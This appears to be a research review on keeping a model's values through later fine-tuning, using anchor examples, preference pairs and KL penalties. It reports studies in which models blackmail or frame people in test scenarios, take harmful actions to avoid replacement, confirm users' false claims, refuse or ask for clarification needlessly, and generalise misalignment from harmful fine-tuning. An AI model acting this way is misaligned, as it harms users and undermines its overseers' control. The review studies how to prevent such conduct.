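To test this explanation, they had another model write a supporting and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 when the supporting response was chosen, but moved it only partway towards opposition when the opposing response was chosen, because earlier training had made that position unlikely. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, left support almost unchanged in both cases, though support changed more with a weaker penalty.

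In the business-plan example, a concise response that praises the plan could be much better than a rambling one that also praises it, but preferring the concise one teaches nothing about honesty. A useful pair would have two responses of similar length and style, only one of which mentions the missing forecast.

### Choosing preference data to limit forgetting

Preference training can also damage a model's other abilities. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, looked for the preference pairs that cause this damage. For each pair, they computed the reference margin, which is the starting model's average log-probability per token for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one. They divided a dataset of human preferences into fifths by the size of this margin, counting positive margins three times as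 heavily as negative ones, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth with DPO.

In the table, forgetting is the average drop in score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following, code and maths. The gain is the increase in how often the model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Both are in percentage points.

| Size of reference margin | Forgetting | Gain in preference accuracy |
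|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 0.08 | 3.33 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 |
| Largest fifth | 3.48 | 1.75 |

Because of the weighting, the largest fifth probably consists mostly of pairs on which the model already strongly favoured the chosen response. The model learned least from these pairs, and they caused by far the most forgetting. Pairs whose responses differed greatly in length also caused more forgetting (2.19 points, against 0.38 for those closest in length).

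The full method combines both measures with a preference for pairs whose vocabulary differs from that of the general tests. Training on the 5% of harmlessness pairs it selected limited forgetting to 0.93 points, compared with 5.42 for the full dataset. A random 5% reduced forgetting to 1.08, so most of that improvement came from training on less data. The selection made a clearer difference to what the model learned, as the model gained 10.82 points from the selected pairs and 7.00 from random ones.

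Training on the easiest 5% of pairs, ranked by validation loss, caused 5.41 points of forgetting, as much as training on the entire dataset. Sanyal et al. found that favouring easy examples reduces forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, where easy examples produce small errors. DPO doesn't offer this protection at the start of training, because it initially gives every pair the same weight.

Leaving out hard pairs can also remove a whole skill from the data. Gao and colleagues found that many difficult pairs involved maths. Mistral scored 40.7% on school maths problems before preference training, 30.4% after DPO on all pairs, 28.6% after DPO on the easiest 60% and 14.5% after DPO on the easiest half. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, and three other models lost at most two points. Still, the result is another reason to check which skills the data would lose before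 discarding examples by difficulty.

### From learning preferences to keeping them

These studies all teach a model preferences, but none replays old preference pairs while the model learns something else, so they don't show whether clear-cut or borderline pairs make better anchors. The work on forgetting is about choosing new data that cause little forgetting, and it measures general abilities rather than values.

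With the old model as the reference, DPO removes the advantage that borderline anchors have with hard labels, as matching logits does. Suppose the old model's log-probability for the chosen response exceeds that for the rejected one by 6 in one pair and by 0.5 in another, and fine-tuning lowers both differences by 1. As with refusals, the borderline preference reverses first. With $\beta = 1$, $\Delta$ is −1 for both pairs, so the DPO loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.73 with respect to each difference. A logistic loss on the differences themselves would have gradients of magnitude 0.007 and 0.62.

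Unlike logit matching, DPO pushes the model towards the preferred response even before any drift, and continues to do so after the old preference has returned. It therefore tends to strengthen a preference, as it did with support for immigration in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues. To keep a preference at its old strength, a developer could instead minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2$, which is zero as long as the difference hasn't changed. This loss would also preserve the old model's mistaken preferences, and none of these studies tests it.

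Some advice about building preference pairs should apply to anchors whichever loss the developer uses. The two responses should differ in the value at stake and be similar in length and style. People should check the label when the judge gives the two responses similar scores, since annotators often disagree about such pairs. Tracking the probability of the chosen response during DPO training is also useful, because the gap between the two responses can grow even as both become less likely.

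## Preserving honesty, independence from the user and ethical judgement

Refusals are easy to count before and after fine-tuning, but honesty, independence and ethical judgement are harder to measure because no one kind of response is always correct. For example, a model should agree with a user only when the user is right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, judge the user's claim separately from the model's response. They label the claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable, and place the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge, through clarifying questions and neutrality, to explicit validation. The model fails if it doesn't challenge a claim that needs correcting. Their automated grader agreed with the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

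### What takes the place of a refusal line

When a user makes a false claim, the boundary is between correcting it and going along with it. A developer can compare the probabilities of the two responses, as with refusing and answering. They should also ask the model about the claim directly, because a model without the relevant knowledge can't correct it.

Resistance to pressure is a comparison between two conversations:

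$$\text{shift} = P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{question}) - P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{question and pressure})$$

The shift should be close to zero if the user merely insists. Pressure can also be subtle. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. Anchors for this value should therefore include some of the context the deployed model will see.

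When a model responds to a moral dilemma, it can recommend something wrong, overlook the ethical problem, or avoid giving any advice, and several quite different responses may be good. Because these responses don't form a pair of opposites, a developer needs a list of requirements for a good response. The boundary is the point at which a response stops meeting those requirements.

The table gives an example of each kind. The borderline examples only apply if the model sometimes goes along with the user, which the developer would have to check by sampling.

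| Value | Clear-cut | Borderline | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false claim | A user says vaccines contain microchips and asks how to remove one | A user asks how to store leftover antibiotics, which they say cured their last cold | A user says that minimum wages destroy jobs and wants help with a speech |
| Resisting pressure to agree | A user insists that 7 × 8 is 54 | A nervous novelist says for the third time that the book is finished, although the plot has a hole | A user rejects the model's reading of an ambiguous lease and offers a plausible alternative |
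| Advising on a dilemma | A user asks whether to forge a colleague's signature to meet a deadline | A user wants an advert for their house and mentions a leak they have painted over | A user asks whether to move a parent with dementia into a care home against her wishes |

If every anchor calls for correction, a model could learn to contradict everybody, just as it learns to refuse too much when every anchor is a refusal. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar failure. After the researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on examples in which the assistant asked for clarification of vague requests, it began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but none showed when not to ask. The anchors should therefore pair a false claim about antibiotics, which the assistant corrects, with a true one, which it simply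 agrees with.

### How these values fade

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken values just as it weakens refusals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama 3.1 model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals and fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness or coding. The table gives percentage scores on English questions about animals and about moral uncertainty.

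| Training | Compassion for animals | Moral reasoning under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| Helpfulness data | 35.7 | 46.4 |
| Coding data | 65.2 | 71.9 |

The helpfulness data came from Dolly, the harmless collection that Bach and colleagues used in their work on refusals. After the model was trained on it, its score for acknowledging that animals can feel fell from 83% to 33%. The compassion test has only 30 English questions, but the coding-trained model also scored much higher than the helpfulness-trained model on 84 questions in other languages (48.6% against 22.9%). The difference between the two models on moral uncertainty disappeared when the test included Malay and Hindi. The results fit the earlier finding that the need for anchors depends on the new data.

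Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on three small datasets meant to teach no trait. On average, the model became less caring towards users and slightly more willing to help with harmful requests. When they trained it on specific traits, its other traits tended to move towards those of the base model. Across 24 traits, the correlation between this drift and the difference between the two models was 0.88. Anchors for values may therefore have to counter a general drift towards the base model as well as damage specific to the new task.

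### Three hundred examples of good behaviour

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, tested whether a small set of examples of good behaviour can stop bad behaviour from spreading. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They wanted the model to learn the medical behaviour but stay well behaved elsewhere. The bad medical advice stood in for any behaviour a developer wants in only one setting.

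For protection, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. They compared seven ways of using such data:

- mixing the examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- adding a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on the examples close to the original model's
- keeping the model's internal representations of the examples close to the original ones
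- removing from each training step the part that lies along the examples' gradients
- running DPO on preferred and rejected responses alongside the main training
- Safe LoRA, which projects the parameter changes onto a direction associated with safety training
- O-LoRA, which confines the new task and the examples to separate sets of parameter changes

Simply mixing in the examples failed and made the model slightly worse on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model learned less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO best balanced the two aims. Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it off their plots.

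In the second experiment, on flattery, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked for the answer. In others, the user proposed a correct answer and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at maths, but it also began confirming false answers to other maths problems and, less often, false claims about capital cities and medicine. Azarbal and colleagues counted a confirmation as flattery only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly.

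The protective examples showed the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities. Removing the conflicting part of each training step gave the best compromise, and the KL penalty and the constraint on representations also looked promising. The ranking of these methods is uncertain because results varied a lot over six training runs. The effect of subject matter was clearer. Only corrections of false answers about common divisors prevented flattery on that subject. Anchor examples that correct geography may therefore do little for a model that is learning to agree with users about arithmetic.

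Mixing failed partly because of the examples used. The 300 responses came from a preference dataset, and some were merely better than a bad alternative. To explain the large gap between mixing and the KL penalty, the researchers pointed out that the original model hadn't written the responses. Mixing taught the model the quirks of that dataset, while the KL penalty, like matching stored outputs, tied it to its own earlier behaviour. Mixing worked better with a larger and more varied safety dataset. The experiment didn't test mixing with good responses written by the original model.

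### One trigger and five triggers

Azarbal and colleagues also built a toy version of the problem. They taught another small Gemma model to name a colour when given a point and a trigger word. The trigger words came from seven categories, including animals, foods, positive emotions, negative emotions and random strings. The model learned the rule perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on nine positive-emotion words with the colours swapped, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

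Next, they added a single trigger from another category, paired with 20 points. The model gave the right colours for that trigger but usually not for other words in its category. For example, using "pizza" as the anchor didn't protect "burger". Random strings were the exception, as adding just one restored much of the accuracy on triggers the model hadn't trained on.

With five triggers from one category, accuracy rose on the rest of that category. When the triggers were objects, foods, actions or animals, it also rose on other categories. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect. Accuracy on them rose slowly, and the gains seldom extended to other categories.

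The original model was right about every trigger, so its accuracy did not show which categories would be hardest to protect. Categories closer to the new behaviour were harder to protect. The model had to learn a different colour for "happy" while keeping the old one for "sad", even though the words have much in common. Similarly, a company that trains a model to be warm towards grieving customers might need the most anchors for cases where a grieving customer says something false. Such cases may be borderline for the new training even if they are clear-cut for the old model.

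### Choosing what to mix in

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from mixing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They added about 270 ordinary instructions with responses to each dataset of 5,400 examples, an addition of 5%.

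They also tried choosing these examples by how badly misaligned models predict them. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(d)$ be the original model's average loss per token on the response in example $d$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}(d)$ the average loss of several models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned. The score is

$$s(d) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

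where the small number $\varepsilon$ stops examples with tiny losses from dominating. A high score means that the original model finds the response natural and the misaligned models don't. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so a developer could compute the scores before seeing a customer's data.

The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets. The last column shows whether the model could still learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, so a figure close to the one in the top row is better.

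| Protection | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Random examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Highest scores | 2.3 | 17.0 | 36.4 |
| Highest scores, without refusals | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| Random requests, original model's responses | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |

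Random examples removed most of the misalignment. Choosing the highest-scoring examples made no difference until the researchers also filtered out refusals, which were common among those examples. Refusals seem to be poor anchors for general good behaviour, even though misaligned models predict them badly. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset, so the gap between 2.2% and 1.0% is suggestive at best.

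The score favours responses that are likely under the original model but have become unlikely under misaligned models. These are mostly clear-cut examples where the learned behaviour is at risk, such as the refusals in Faroese that drift in an unprotected direction, rather than borderline ones in the usual sense.

Azarbal and colleagues used a similar number of examples and found that mixing failed. The models and the thresholds for misalignment differed, but the quality and variety of the examples are the most likely explanation for the different result. The original model's responses also kept the answers more coherent than random examples did, which again suggests that unfamiliar responses themselves do some damage.

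Azarbal and colleagues applied their KL penalty to the protective examples, while Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the new training data. Penalising the new data makes it harder for the model to learn anything unusual. When Kaczér and colleagues redefined the symbols of arithmetic, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on the easiest altered version, and the penalised model scored zero. A developer who trains a model to match its old outputs should therefore do so on the anchors rather than on the new data.

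Timing also matters. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models correct financial or medical advice before or after harmful fine-tuning. The advice reversed much of the damage when given afterwards, but protected models unreliably when given beforehand. One model that received it beforehand ended up worse after training on risky financial advice than it would have without it. The researchers also mixed examples into harmful fine-tuning of GPT-4.1, and found that the model's own answers to questions about itself protected it better than ordinary instructions did. That comparison covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that anchors can protect general character without resembling the new task or the test.

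### Hard questions with well-reasoned answers

People often take Anthropic's work on ethical dilemmas as a case for training on difficult examples. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 by giving it a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. The table shows how further training changed this rate.

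| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In all the responses behind the 15% figure, the assistant resisted temptation. Kutasov and colleagues got the 3% figure by adding instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules when generating responses, then removing the instructions before training. In the resulting responses, the assistant explained why the unethical option was wrong, whereas in many of the earlier ones it had ignored that option.

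In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automatic defences should be able to shut off, because attacks are moving faster than staff can approve countermeasures. The assistant declines to name a threshold because it doesn't know enough and the decision should involve other people. But it gives definite advice on how to decide, telling the architect to find out why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout and to let the system take small, reversible steps without approval.

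The question is hard, but the main points of the answer follow from stated principles about honesty and human oversight, so another careful writer with the same principles would probably make similar ones. A borderline example, by contrast, is an input on which the old model gives inconsistent answers. Nobody measured how often Sonnet 4 did this on these questions, and it may have answered some of the hard ones well from the start.

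The researchers produced the advice data by drafting each question, improving it, drafting a response, and having Claude rewrite the response using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. When they skipped improving the questions, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. When they skipped rewriting the responses, it was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the better responses.

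That also makes it hard to tell what "better" means here, because rewriting may have changed the reasoning, tone, length and structure all at once. The advice data differed from the near-test data in subject, format and how the researchers produced the responses, so the 28-fold reduction in text can't be attributed to any one of these. The researchers also didn't test easy questions with equally careful answers, so for now the results support using careful reasoning in anchors much more strongly than they support using difficult questions.

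Training on scenarios close to the test can also improve results on the test more than behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The flattery experiment, where only closely related examples helped, differed in that it gave a very small model plain corrections, with no principle that might carry over from capital cities to arithmetic.

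Google DeepMind's team used a similar method on Gemini 3 Flash. Training on difficult advice improved the model's results on all four tests to some degree, including one in which a simulated therapy client tries to get the model to endorse delusions. The model also picked up habits of style from the data. When the researchers removed examples that opened with a direct verdict, the share of responses that opened that way fell from 52% to 41%. Anchors with carefully written answers should therefore vary in form, or the model will learn the form along with the value.

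### Teaching the reasons before the examples

An anchor shows a model what to do but may not show it why. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this by training two copies of a Llama base model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents appealed to affordability and the other to American values. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions.

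This extra stage between general training and fine-tuning is called midtraining. Li and colleagues used it to teach models the reasoning behind a set of rules on self-preservation, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations that followed the rules. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
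| No such training | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. Explanations also helped the models apply the rules honestly. When the documents contained only rules, Qwen2.5 twisted them to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

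The same anchor example could therefore protect different things in different models. Correcting a claim about antibiotics might preserve honesty in a model that has learned to connect such corrections with honesty, but only a fact about antibiotics in another model. A developer can influence what the example protects, without repeating the midtraining, by including the reason for the behaviour in the response.

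It is less clear how long the effects of such training last. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then ran reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses. The improvement survived, but the rewards targeted harmlessness, so they encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 stories and articles about AI systems that behaved well, and another copy on ones about systems that behaved badly. Both then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The first model still did better on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, but the two didn't differ consistently in realistic conversations or in tasks where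 they acted on their own. The documents were about AI systems in general and didn't explain a set of rules, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. It suggests that documents alone are a weak defence, and that later training also needs examples of the behaviour.

Such examples can take up a small share of later training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with difficult conversations that tested truthfulness, fairness, caution and similar traits. The resulting model did better than one trained only on the standard mixture on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and significantly worse on three. When the researchers later trained both models to give bad medical advice, the one trained on the difficult conversations kept more of its good behaviour.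 However, it had started from a higher level, and the researchers say more work is needed to find out what made it more resistant.

None of these experiments replayed examples of good judgement during unrelated fine-tuning and measured what the model kept. Except for the tests of later persistence, they show how to teach values, and a model that already has those values may need much less training to keep them. Teaching can also be slow. *BrokenMath* (2025) reports that training a small Qwen model mostly on examples of resisting flawed maths problems lowered its rate of sycophancy, or undue agreement, only from 55.5% to 50.9%.

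### Training one value can shift another

Training on anchors for one value may also change others. Hunter and colleagues trained three models on 50 examples of each of 24 traits, one trait at a time, and measured the effect on the others. The other traits typically shifted by about a quarter as much as the intended one. Some of these shifts were unwelcome. Training for cooperation made all three models more inclined to help with harmful requests, and training for rule-based ethics made them more inclined to preserve themselves. The examples never isolated a single trait, since any natural response reveals several, and each model had only one run per trait.

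The shifts were also hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual shifts, compared with 0.71 for results from other models trained on the same examples. A developer could therefore test an anchor set on a cheaper model first and look for damage to values that the set doesn't mention.

One possible cause is that models don't distinguish between different kinds of "good". *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that moral content influences many models' judgements of grammar and economic value. But values that seem related don't always change together. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained Qwen models on flattering responses while artificially supplying an internal signal linked to flattery, so that the models had less need to learn to flatter. In the largest model, this cut flattery by 62% compared with ordinary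 training on the same responses. Refusals of plain harmful requests rose by only 2.1%.

When the user added pressure to comply, the same model refused 41% more often than the ordinarily trained one. This restored nearly all of the refusals lost through training on flattery. Independence from the user seems to support refusal mainly when the user applies pressure. A test of anchors for independence should include harmful requests both with and without pressure, since most of the effect would not have shown up with plain requests alone.

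### One answer or a range for disputed examples

Leaving out disputed examples is the simplest way to treat them, but it leaves the model's behaviour on contested questions unprotected, and fine-tuning could turn a balanced adviser into a partisan one. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary training data shifted models' positions on immigration without anyone intending it.

If the developer's written rules decide a case, the anchor can have a single answer even when outsiders disagree. For example, a civics service with a rule against political persuasion can use a refusal as the anchor. Without such a rule, training on a single verdict makes the model more confident than informed people's views justify. Suppose six out of ten informed people would advise moving the parent with dementia into a care home, and let $p$ be the probability that the model recommends the move. If "move her" is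 the only label, training keeps raising $p$ towards 100%. If six responses favour moving and four oppose it, the average training signal is $0.6 - p$, which reaches zero when $p$ is 60%.

That keeps the right proportions, but two people with the same problem could get opposite advice by chance. It is usually better for each response to cover the range of views. A good answer about the care home would discuss the mother's safety, her wishes, whether she can still decide for herself, and options such as a trial stay. It could lean either way as long as it gave its reasons. The developer can require the parts people agree on and leave the verdict open. Jagadeesh and colleagues' method suits this well because it rewards any response that meets a list of criteria, without needing a model answer.

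There is some indirect evidence for variety. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that later training reverses good behaviour more strongly when the model has concentrated it on a few responses. In the simplest version of their theory, the force that undoes good behaviour is proportional to

$$\sum_i \tilde{\pi}_i^2$$

where $\tilde{\pi}_i$ is the probability of option $i$ among the well-behaved ones. The sum is 1 if the model always chooses the same option and 0.25 if it divides its choices equally among four. Their experiments on safety training with more and less varied data agreed with this prediction. But variety of wording is enough to lower the sum, so a developer could get this benefit while keeping a single verdict. Huang and colleagues didn't test disputed questions.

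A model trained on many balanced answers may start balancing everything and tell the user that experts disagree about whether vaccines contain microchips. Developers therefore need to pair disputed anchors with settled ones on the same subject. For example, one user could claim that minimum wages destroy jobs, which economists disagree about, and another could claim that no country has ever had a minimum wage, which is false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' labels for claims would help developers build such sets.

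Who decides what falls within the range is partly a political question. In its summary of work by Jagadeesh and colleagues, OpenAI says that the choice of values for AI systems "requires societal deliberation and collective input". A developer can at least have people with different views check the range before training. After training, it makes no sense to count a changed verdict as forgetting. The developer could instead sample 20 responses to each disputed question before and after fine-tuning, and check whether the responses still cover the agreed points and whether the balance of verdicts has changed.
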